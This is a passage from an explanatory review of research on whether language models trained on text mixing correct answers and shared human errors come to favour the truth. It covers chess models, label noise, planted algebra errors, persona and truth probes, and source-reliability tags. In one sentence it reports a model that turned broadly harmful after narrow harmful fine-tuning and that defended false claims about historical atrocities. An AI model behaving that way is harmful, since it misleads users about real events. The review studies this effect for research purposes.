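Sharpening whole answers avoids this problem but is hard to do exactly, because it requires comparing every possible continuation. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer, then accepting or rejecting the new version under a rule that favours versions to which the model assigns higher probability. On mathematics, programming and science questions, base models using this method nearly matched, and sometimes beat, models given extra training with automatically checked answers. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) presents an approximation that needs less computation and is based on the same distinction between single words and whole answers.

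The most probable complete answer can express a minority view, because different wordings of the same idea split its probability. If 60 authors correctly explain that past roulette spins don't affect the next one, each in different words, and 40 authors write exactly "black is due", then "black is due" is the most probable complete answer. Misconceptions that circulate as catchphrases therefore have an advantage over explanations that people put in their own words.

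### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where players have skill ratings and a computer can judge every move. They started with about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, then filtered them. One model, ChessFormer 1000, was trained only on players rated up to 1,000, and two others had rating caps of 1,300 and 1,500. The models were small, with 50 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Their training data recorded each game's moves and result as a string of characters. It did not include the rules, the players' ratings or pictures of the board.

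The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers repeated the games at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500 at the lowest temperature. They surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. A rating of 1,500 puts ChessFormer 1000 roughly 500 points above the best of those players, although the paper elsewhere gives its rating as closer to 1,450.

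The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. Across 100 games played by ChessFormer 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from a given position by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake. If different players go wrong in different positions, or choose different bad moves, each mistake is a minority choice and a majority vote removes it.

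The vote raised the share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice to 29.6%, from 22.6% at a temperature of 1. Many of the other moves may have been nearly as good, but some were presumably mistakes common among players at this level. The experiment did not distinguish these mistakes from the moves that were nearly as good.

### Why the 1,500 model did not improve on its players

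Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the better players' moves were too similar. They support this by suggesting that a player rated 1,000 is like a 1,500 player who makes additional random mistakes, whereas a 1,500 player is not just a 2,000 player who makes more random mistakes. In this view, the 2,000 player knows things that 1,500 players don't, and a vote among 1,500 players can't supply that knowledge.

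To check, they measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. As they had expected, moves varied most in the games capped at 1,000 and least in those capped at 1,500. But almost every position in the middle of a game is unique, so the measurement covers mainly openings, the early middlegame and endgames. It also can't distinguish agreement on the right move from agreement on a wrong one, which would be a shared error.

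Another possible explanation is that a rating of about 1,500 is the limit for a model of this size, trained in this way, that plays without seeing the board. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both ended up near that rating, even though they learned from players of different strength. If that is the limit, ChessFormer 1500 might have failed even with diverse data. Training larger models on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

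More recent work shows that models can learn stronger play from human games, but does not settle this question. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a model with 210 million parameters on about a billion games in which both players were rated at least 1,800. Against ChessFormer 1500, it won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7. The two models differed, as did the players they learned from, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Badanin measured the model's strength on a scale set by Stockfish, which is not comparable with the players' Lichess ratings, so it is unclear whether the model surpassed the players.

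Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of up to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and lower temperatures again improved the answers. This supports the idea that low temperature removes some noise, but it doesn't show that a model surpassed the people who wrote its training text.

### Three ways to surpass the sources

The chess result concerns authors who all answer the same kinds of question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this case skill denoising, one of three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. The second, skill selection, relies on different authors knowing about different subjects. In the third, skill generalisation, the model combines knowledge from several authors to answer a question that none of them could.

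They tested all three with an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert believed a mix of true and false facts and wrote paragraphs about them. Because the names were fictional, the language models could not have learned the facts beforehand.

In the denoising experiment, every expert wrote about the whole world, and each false belief was an independent random substitution, such as the wrong country in place of the right one. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model's accuracy was above 80% at a temperature of 0 but stayed close to the experts' own accuracy at a temperature of 1. This is case A on a larger scale, since about 20 experts give the true answer to each question and the other 80 are spread over many false ones.

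Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are rarely so independent, because people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions about it. Skill selection is their answer to this problem. They drop the assumption that all authors are equally likely to answer every question, so the mixture becomes

f(y|x) = Σ g(i|x) f_i(y|x)

where g(i|x) is the probability that a text about question x comes from author i. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is right about 50% of legal questions and 90% of medical ones. If a test has equal numbers of both, each of them scores 70%. A model that learned from equal amounts of their writing on both subjects would also score 70% at a temperature of 1. If each writes 90% of the texts in their own field, however, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%. It beats both authors without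 any vote.

For two authors, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of improvement requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

where r is an author's expected reward on question x and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, each author has to write more, on the whole, about the questions they answer better. This is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects, the condition could hold, but mixing in the doctor's answers would still make the model worse than the lawyer alone.

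If people write most about what they understand least, selection lowers the model's accuracy instead of raising it. When the lawyer writes 90% of the medical texts and the doctor writes 90% of the legal ones, the model's score drops to 54%. Cunningham makes the same point with astrology, which astrologers write about more than sceptics do. When asked in October 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 simply listed them. Selection could make reasoning errors either less or more common in a model's output. Statisticians write a lot about the gambler's fallacy, but people hoping to win at roulette write many of the texts about it.

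In the selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and varied how strongly experts kept to the areas they knew. At the loosest setting, an expert with 90% accuracy in an area had a 92% chance of including a fact from it, and an expert who knew nothing about the area had a 20% chance. At the strictest setting, the chances were 90% and 0%. With enough experts, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, and accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

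The experiment is weaker evidence about shared misconceptions than its motivation suggests. The non-experts wrote less often about what they didn't know, but their false beliefs were still chosen at random, separately for each non-expert. The high accuracy may therefore come partly from scattered errors cancelling out. A harder test would give all the non-experts the same false belief and reduce the experts' share of the writing until the model switched to the wrong answer.

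In the skill generalisation experiment, each expert knew one subject area and made no mistakes. The model had to answer questions that combined facts from different experts, such as which award a film's screenwriter had received, when one expert knew the screenwriter and another knew the award. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly but answered 34% of the combined questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Describing the facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%. Letting the model name the screenwriter before giving the award raised it to over 60%, because each step then needed only a fact that some expert had written down.

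Combining facts in this way could let a model work out an answer that no author gave. However, every fact in the experiment's training text was true, so the experiment does not show whether a model can use the same ability to correct an error that the text's authors share.

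## Experiments that train models on right and wrong answers together

In ordinary training text, nobody knows how many writers make a given mistake or how similar their mistakes are. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in the training data, because they then know the right answers, the proportion of wrong ones, and whether the wrong ones follow a pattern.

### Mislabelled images

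Early experiments of this kind used image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, repeated each training picture many times, once with its correct label and the other times with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, their best network still recognised 91% of new handwritten digits. With ten random labels for every correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

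These results are less surprising given how often each label appears. When a digit has one correct label and 100 random ones, about ten of the random labels are also correct by chance. The correct label therefore appears about 11 times in 101, and each of the nine wrong labels about 10 times. The correct label is still the most common, and with enough pictures a network can learn from this small difference. More random labels required more data. With ten random labels per correct one, 2,000 correctly labelled digits were enough for 90% accuracy, but with fifty the network needed 10,000.

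Rolnick and colleagues also made one wrong label more common than the others. Accuracy barely changed until that label was almost as common as the correct one, and then it fell.

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, compared random mislabelling with a fully systematic kind, in which every mislabelled picture got the label of the next category on the list. Every mislabelled cat, for example, became a deer. Their networks' accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures was as follows (CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories):

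| Wrong labels in training | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, systematic | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 94.2% | 79.0% | 75.5% |
| One third | 89.2% | 88.0% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| One half | 85.4% | 40.7% | 61.7% | 33.4% |

When a third of the labels were wrong, accuracy hardly depended on whether the errors were systematic. When half were wrong, systematic errors made the wrong label as common as the correct one, so the network could not learn from the labels which was correct, and accuracy fell sharply. Peng and Jin did not test higher proportions of systematic errors, at which we would expect the network to learn mostly the wrong labels.

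Peng and Jin also investigated why random errors do so little damage. At each training step, every example in a batch pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction. In a small language model at the start of training, the pushes from two uncorrupted examples had an average similarity of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For two randomly corrupted examples, it was 0.001. When half the examples were corrupted, doubling the batch from four to eight nearly doubled the combined push of the uncorrupted examples, from 4.19 to 7.88, but raised that of the corrupted ones only from 1.42 to 2.06. Systematic errors should push in a common direction and add up like correct examples, but Peng and Jin measured only random ones.

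### Random errors in text

Language models also tolerate random errors. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) reports that 5% random noise raised the next-word loss by only 0.2%, and that training remained stable at 20% noise. Peng and Jin trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with half of the words it had to predict replaced by random words from the vocabulary and the preceding text left intact. The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

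The rise in loss is almost exactly what copying the training mix would produce, although Peng and Jin call this resilience. A model that copied the mix would give half its probability to random words. That would halve the probability of each real continuation and add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. The observed rise was 0.72, so GPT-2 seems to have learned the noise along with everything else. The noise did little harm because it was spread over about 50,000 possible words, and sampling at a low temperature would remove most of it.

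Errors that resemble a model's own mistakes do more damage than random ones. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learn to add long numbers partly by training on their own answers to slightly longer sums. The researchers replaced some of these answers either with random numbers of the same length or with versions that had a few digits missing or off by one, as such models' mistakes tend to. The second kind did more harm, even though most of the digits were still right. Training on wrong answers also reinforced them, so the models got worse at sums they had already answered wrongly, but they could still learn to add longer numbers.

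In some fine-tuning experiments, the correctness of the training solutions seems to matter little. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) fine-tuned an existing model on about 4,600 worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The model averaged 63.1% across several benchmarks, only 3.2 points less than after training on correct solutions. Corrupting 70% of the digits in the solutions lowered the score by 4.3 points. The model had already learned mathematics in pretraining, and the examples may mainly have taught it how to set out a long solution, so this is weak evidence about errors in the text from which a model first learns a subject.

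*Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a finding by Havrilla and Iyer that language models tolerate many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but are highly sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil every later step. Many cognitive biases are more like these logical errors. For example, someone estimating the probability that a person is an engineer can ignore how many engineers are in the group, do all the remaining arithmetic correctly, and still get the wrong answer.

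### Right and wrong mathematics in one corpus

Krestnikov trained models on text that gives both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which is closer to what a real corpus contains. The study involved more than 500 training runs, mostly with small models trained from scratch, which therefore had no earlier training to help them identify the right answer.

The problems are school mathematics, such as simplifying expressions, solving equations and differentiating. A program generated them, and algebra software checked the solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for which the answer is 2x + 15. Krestnikov compared two kinds of error:

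- **Random errors** replace a step with a plausible but wrong result, such as 2x + 11. The mistake differs from problem to problem.
- **Coherent errors** apply the same false rule to every problem of a type. One rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. The answer here would be 2x + 5.

### Why comparing pairs of answers misleads

Krestnikov at first tested whether a model gave a higher probability to the correct solution of a new problem or to an incorrect one. But this test favours the correct answer whenever the errors vary.

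Even a model that only copies how often each answer appears in its training text can give the right answer a higher probability than any wrong one. If half the texts give the right answer and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong answers, each wrong answer appears in 5% of the texts. The right answer then gets 50/55, or 91%, of the combined probability when paired with any wrong answer.

The current version of the study instead counts every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced:

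share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong answer))

where the sum covers all of those wrong answers. A model that copies frequencies now scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 59.0%. Its share would have been 77.6% if compared with only one wrong answer, and it won 87.4% of such comparisons. The pairwise measures therefore overstated how far the result exceeded 50% by a factor of three to four.

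The table shows the share for models of different sizes. In the second corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution.

| Parameters | Random errors, main corpus | Random errors, second corpus | Coherent errors, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

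A model that can't work out the right answer also scores below 50%, so the low figures for small models in the main corpus don't show that they favoured errors. In a related test, Krestnikov trained models on data with no false rule, and the model with 3.5 million parameters still scored only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the one with 86 million.

Models showed no preference for the truth over coherent errors. In the main corpus, they preferred the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of problems. Krestnikov thinks these figures fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. In the second corpus, among problems whose two solutions were equally long, the share was between 49.3% and 49.9%.

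The models' written answers also showed the difference. The 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors factored 70% of expressions correctly, compared with 38% for those trained with coherent errors. The figures for differentiation were 80% and 57%. Neither group could do the multi-step arithmetic.

The preference for correct answers over random errors is modest and depends on the conditions. In a further series with many more problems, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of only 45.5%. The share rose clearly above 50% only in models of 418 million parameters or more with a newer design. The measure also ignores any probability that a model gives to wrong answers outside the program's list, so a model could score above 50% partly because it had learned the correct rule better than the range of possible mistakes.

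### Making the errors more common

Krestnikov also varied the proportion of wrong solutions. Pairwise comparison is a fair test for coherent errors because each problem has only one wrong answer. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, models with 3.5 million parameters gave the right one a higher probability on 47% of problems. This fell to 28% when 60% of the solutions were wrong, so a modest majority for the false rule was enough to make the models usually favor the false answer. The figure was 15% with 70% wrong solutions and 10% with 80%.

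Random errors had a much weaker effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would answer correctly 20% of the time. Krestnikov's two 86-million-parameter models averaged 36%. Wrong answers outnumbered the correct one, but no single wrong answer was as common, so a low temperature would usually still favour the correct answer. The two tests used models of different sizes, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast between them matches what the arithmetic of majority votes predicts.

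### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov designed the study around the idea that training resembles compression. One short rule that produces thousands of correct answers takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. A learner with limited capacity might therefore learn the rule and predict the mistakes poorly, which would favour correct answers. A coherent false rule can be as short as the correct one, so the learner should learn it just as well.

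This fits the results for the 86-million-parameter models, but models that simply copied frequencies would also show no preference against coherent errors. Krestnikov therefore ran two more experiments to test whether compression was responsible.

In one of them, each type of problem had several false rules, and the program picked one at random for each problem. Every rule was simple, but a learner would also have to store which rule applied where. With ten rules and 5,000 problems, that record would take about 16,600 bits (5,000 × log₂ 10). If compression produced the preference, more rules should have raised the correct answer's share. The results for models with 3.5 million parameters were:

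| False rules per problem type | Pairwise wins for the correct answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 78% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 85% | 42% |
| 10 | 88% | 39% |

The pairwise measure rose as predicted, but the share fell. Adding rules only divided the same amount of error among more wrong answers, which made each one easier for the right answer to beat.

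Models this small might have been unable to show a real preference. The other experiment included larger models and used false systems that took progressively longer to describe. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's probability against a single wrong answer rose from 55.6% for the simplest system to 71.8% for the most complex. Its share against all the wrong answers again did not increase, going from 55.6% to 51.3%.

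The simplest system in this experiment is the one exception to the finding about coherent errors. It used a single false rule, but the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size, from 63.0% at 12 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Some consistent false rules may therefore be harder to learn than the true one, although the correct answer's advantage was smaller in larger models.

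The first version of the study, from March 2026, made much stronger claims. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim that the preference for truth grows with the number or complexity of the false rules, and now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not a mechanism they demonstrated. The first version also reported that models still preferred the truth when random errors made up 90% of the solutions, a result Krestnikov no longer counts as evidence because it rests on pairwise comparisons.

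### Errors that a model can predict

Another experiment varied whether a model could predict which error would occur. Each false answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus one of ten fixed amounts. In the predictable version, a digit calculated from the problem determined which amount to add. For example, 12 × 7 might always become 88 because its digit selected the amount 4. In the comparison version, the errors were random. Krestnikov scored both versions against the same set of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem.

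In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 55% with random errors and about 43% with predictable ones. The share rose back towards 50% when the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which made it harder to learn.

The models had learned the pattern only partly. Of the probability they gave to the correct answer and the predicted wrong answer combined, between 64% and 72% went to the correct one. A model that copied frequencies would give it 50% if it had fully learned the pattern and about 91% if it had not learned it at all. Krestnikov cautions that a share below 50% may only mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer, since the two versions used different problems. The experiment supports the idea that predictable errors survive better than random ones, but it does not show that models come to prefer those errors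 to correct answers.

### From false algebra to cognitive biases

A cognitive bias resembles a coherent error because the wrong answer is predictable from the question. Anchoring is an especially close match for Krestnikov's predictable errors, since a number in the question affects how far people's estimates shift. If the resemblance holds, next-word training alone should not filter out biases. How often a model reproduces a bias would depend mainly on how common the biased answer is in training text that resembles the question.

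Models can learn errors even when the rules behind them are inconsistent with each other. In another condition, the false rules made additions come out one too high and subtractions two too low, and small models ranked the correct answer first on only 49% of problems. People's biases can also conflict, but each one may still be regular enough for a model to learn.

Human biases are less regular than a false rule of algebra, so these results should be applied to them with caution. For example, students who got Tversky and Kahneman's hospital problem wrong did not all choose the same answer. People's anchored estimates also vary widely around a shifted middle. Such data contain both a shared error and random errors. Training might preserve the shared error, while sampling at a low temperature might remove much of the random error.

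Krestnikov's true and false rules were also about equally simple. In the hospital problem, saying that equal percentages are equally likely is easier than working out how samples of different sizes vary. Models often learn simple patterns first, so they might pick up the biased answer more readily than the correct one, but the experiments do not test this.

Outside a textbook exercise, though, false beliefs have consequences that can conflict with other facts. Krestnikov added checks that linked an answer in one area of mathematics to a result in another. The correct answer then won 61% to 71% of pairwise comparisons against coherent errors, compared with about half without the checks. This suggests that a false rule is less likely to prevail when the same text contains evidence against it. However, Krestnikov did not measure the share in this condition.

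Real text also contains clues about who wrote it and how reliable they are, but most of these experiments deliberately leave those clues out. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a very small model can learn to separate true statements from false ones when true statements tend to appear together.

Attempts to extend this work from mathematics to ordinary language have had mixed results. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, either at random or consistently. Models again showed no preference for the original paragraphs over consistently altered ones. For random replacements, the test could not show whether errors had cancelled out. There were more than 2,700 possible wrong answers on average, so even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name a share of less than 6%.

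Contradictions about real people and events may also be harder to study than contradictions about invented ones. Pham and colleagues took models trained on conflicting facts and replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a model trained on only one version. In the largest GPT-2 model, replacing activity in the same layer changed the answer 21% of the time for invented people, but only 9% of the time for real people and events. Parts of the model that specialised in one of the two competing facts were also far more common for invented people. The conflicts that researchers plant may therefore be tidier than those a model learns from human writing.

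A more direct test would be to train models on people's actual answers to questions like the hospital problem, controlling the proportion of biased answers. Researchers could raise that proportion step by step and see whether the model's usual answer changes when the biased answer becomes the most common, or earlier because the biased rule is easier to learn.

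## How models learn which texts to trust

The experiments with planted errors mostly hid who was writing, which ordinary text reveals. A gambler's forum post and a statistics textbook differ in vocabulary, spelling and layout before either makes a claim about roulette. Training pushes a model to pick up these differences because they help it predict the next word.

Suppose that gamblers wrote half the texts about six reds in a row and statisticians wrote the other half, and that 90% of the gamblers but only 10% of the statisticians continue with "black". With no clue to the author, the best a model can do is to give "black" a probability of 50%. Now suppose that every text opens with one of two phrases, one of them nine times as common among gamblers and the other nine times as common among statisticians. After the gamblers' phrase, Bayes' law puts the chance that a gambler is writing at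 90%, and the probability of "black" becomes

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

After the statisticians' phrase, it is 18%. The average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, although the model has not determined which answer about roulette is correct. It has learned both answers and a way to choose between them, so the error has neither averaged out nor spread to every context.

Models represent a good deal about who is writing. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of language models with 1.5 billion parameters. After at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article, probes on the later layers correctly identified the writer of every test article from among 13 Guardian writers. The writers may have covered different subjects, so the probes may have used subject matter as well as style.

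### The persona hypothesis

The main experiments on whether models use such clues to separate truth from error date from 2023 and 2024. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note that no single source is right about everything. A health agency may be reliable on vaccines and a newspaper on elections. If their texts share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, a model can treat them as one group, which Joshi and colleagues call a persona. The persona hypothesis is that models infer from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful group is writing and continue the text accordingly, but that they can do this only if truthful sources have features in common.

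Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, an early model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. They trained a probe to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be true. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, peaked at about 65%. This was better than guessing but far from reliable, and the researchers suggest that the probe may have picked up on the question's style or a false assumption in it.

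They then fine-tuned Alpaca on either the true or the false answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. As a control, they fine-tuned it on ordinary trivia questions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers on the held-out questions and on a second set of misconceptions from another benchmark.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Second set, human judges |
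|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning switched Alpaca to a persona it had already learned, because learning that blood type does not affect personality cannot teach a model that one day's weather is little evidence about the climate. Training on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions had almost the same effect as training on four-fifths, which also suggests that fine-tuning selected a persona the model already had.

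On the second set, fine-tuning on false answers clearly lowered the score, but fine-tuning on true answers raised it by only five points, well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have improved partly by learning to say no.

To test whether truthful sources must have something in common, researchers trained a small model on invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, while some sources used it for subtraction and wrote 1. Every equation began with a label for its source. In the training data, three sources used all four operators, and four other sources used only three. The model then had to predict how those four sources would use the missing operator.

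In one version, two of the three complete sources were truthful on nearly everything and the third on almost nothing. The model then predicted that a truthful source would use the missing operator correctly and an untruthful one would use it incorrectly. In the other version, each complete source was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between sources. The training data still included the true meaning of every operator, but the model predicted that even the most truthful of the four partial sources would use the missing operator incorrectly, because the complete source most like it did.

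The result of this second version may also apply to cognitive biases. If the people who avoid one bias are not recognisably the same people who avoid the next, a corpus can contain the right answer to every question and still give a model no general way to find it. Unlike real text, the experiment's text labelled every source openly, and its true and false answers were equally easy to compute.

### Two answers side by side

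Joshi and colleagues also probed the arithmetic model just before it gave its answer for the missing operator. One probe could recover the true result 93% of the time for the least truthful source, and another could recover the false result 79% of the time for the most truthful source. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation succeeded only 48% and 24% of the time, respectively. The model had apparently computed both the true and false results, then selected one based on the source.

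Something similar happens in much larger models when they role-play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe to score claims each figure would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

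The models took on the right identity 98% of the time, but the truth score of period falsehoods rose by only 0.05. When the researchers replied that many experts disagreed, the models defended the falsehoods just 14% of the time. The changes were larger in a model that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. The truth score of false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time. A more thorough form of character training raised the truth score of period falsehoods by 0.12, and the models defended them 62% of the time. Playing a part therefore usually leaves the model's view outside the role intact, but more intensive training can start to change it.

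Probes of this kind rely on the finding that true and false statements produce systematically different activity inside a model. Ravfogel and colleagues explain how this difference could arise without anyone labelling statements as true. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, a model that detects one can better predict the next. In news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. The label marks events the article describes as not having happened, so this is indirect evidence that false claims cluster.

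Ravfogel and colleagues' small model memorised the facts in about 1,000 training steps. It began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 steps, and then became less confident of the right answer whenever the preceding statement was false. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 behaves in the same way. Putting two false sentences, instead of two true ones, before a simple factual sentence cut the probability of the correct final word by a factor of 4.55. Ravfogel and colleagues raised that probability again by shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, which suggests that the model uses this direction to make its predictions.

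However, "true" in this work means the most frequent answer in the training data. For the capital of France, the most frequent answer is also the correct one. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise warn that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their period falsehoods scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so these must already have scored about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. This may be because many old books assert them.

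Which answer a model gives also depends on things other than context. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at many points during pretraining. In one test, the prompt gave labelled examples of plainly true and plainly false statements, then asked about statements that sound false but are true, or the reverse. For example, a day on Mercury is longer than a year there. Another test used a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball's price is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

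On these tests, the models switched back and forth between the true and the plausible answer instead of improving steadily. OLMo3 with 32 billion parameters did the same on the bat-and-ball problem, while the 7-billion version mostly gave the tempting answer. On a related test, where the right answer breaks a simple counting pattern, the larger model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training, while its scores on common benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and general ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails. Larger models switched between answers on harder tasks.

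### Random tags that mark good and bad sources

A model that recognises an unreliable source could both imitate it and learn less from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned the model in two stages.

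1. In the first stage, the model saw definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.
2. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with equal numbers carrying the reliable and the unreliable tag. No questions about these aliases appeared in training, so only the tags distinguished the two groups.

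The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. The model was more likely to answer as if a definition were true when that definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. Training loss was practically the same for both groups of definitions, so the difference did not come from memorising one group better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

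The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size, and the team also found it in three other families of language model. Exactly how it works is unclear. When the model processed a question about an alias, probes could not detect which tag the alias's definition had carried. The difference therefore seems to arise when the model learns the definition, and the model probably does not recall the source and discount it when answering. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that the model infers a source's reliability as a hypothesis that explains the rest of the training data.

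In the second stage, some definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and when they merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on one known source more than another, but not that it will rely on a source with a good record more than on an unfamiliar one.

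They also made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right only half the time, the tags had no effect. When the tags were 95% reliable, the model absorbed the reliable source's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional true ones.

### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Real documents are rarely labeled for reliability, but their style may serve as a label. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory biographies, with different birthplaces, universities and so on. One might read like a newspaper article and the other like a novel. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on five differently worded copies of each biography, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

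The model favoured the newspaper over the novel for 63.9% of the facts and over social media for 60.7%. It had a similar preference for scientific reports, and it favoured newspapers and scientific reports about equally. It favoured correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time, though the effect varied from 74.5% for birth dates to none for university subjects. The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not just matching styles. This preference also appeared in models trained mainly on Chinese and was stronger in larger models.

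Li and colleagues suspected that models favour these styles because their content tends to agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed contradictory biographies of the same people to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some of these people, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported one group or the other. They then tested which group's claims the model favoured about the remaining people. The model showed no preference if the neutral texts had supported the two groups equally, but if most had supported one group, it favoured that group. It did the same when the two groups were issues of one newspaper numbered below and above 1,000, so the cue could be more abstract than a name.

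The same method changed the preference for newspapers over novels that Llama 2 had acquired in pretraining. When neutral texts supported newspapers and novels equally, this preference disappeared. When nine out of ten neutral texts supported the novels, the model came to favour novels. Agreement with other text was therefore enough to create, remove or reverse a preference for a source. These experiments used fine-tuning on texts about invented people, so they show that agreement can produce such preferences, but not that it did so in pretraining.

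### Labelling documents by source

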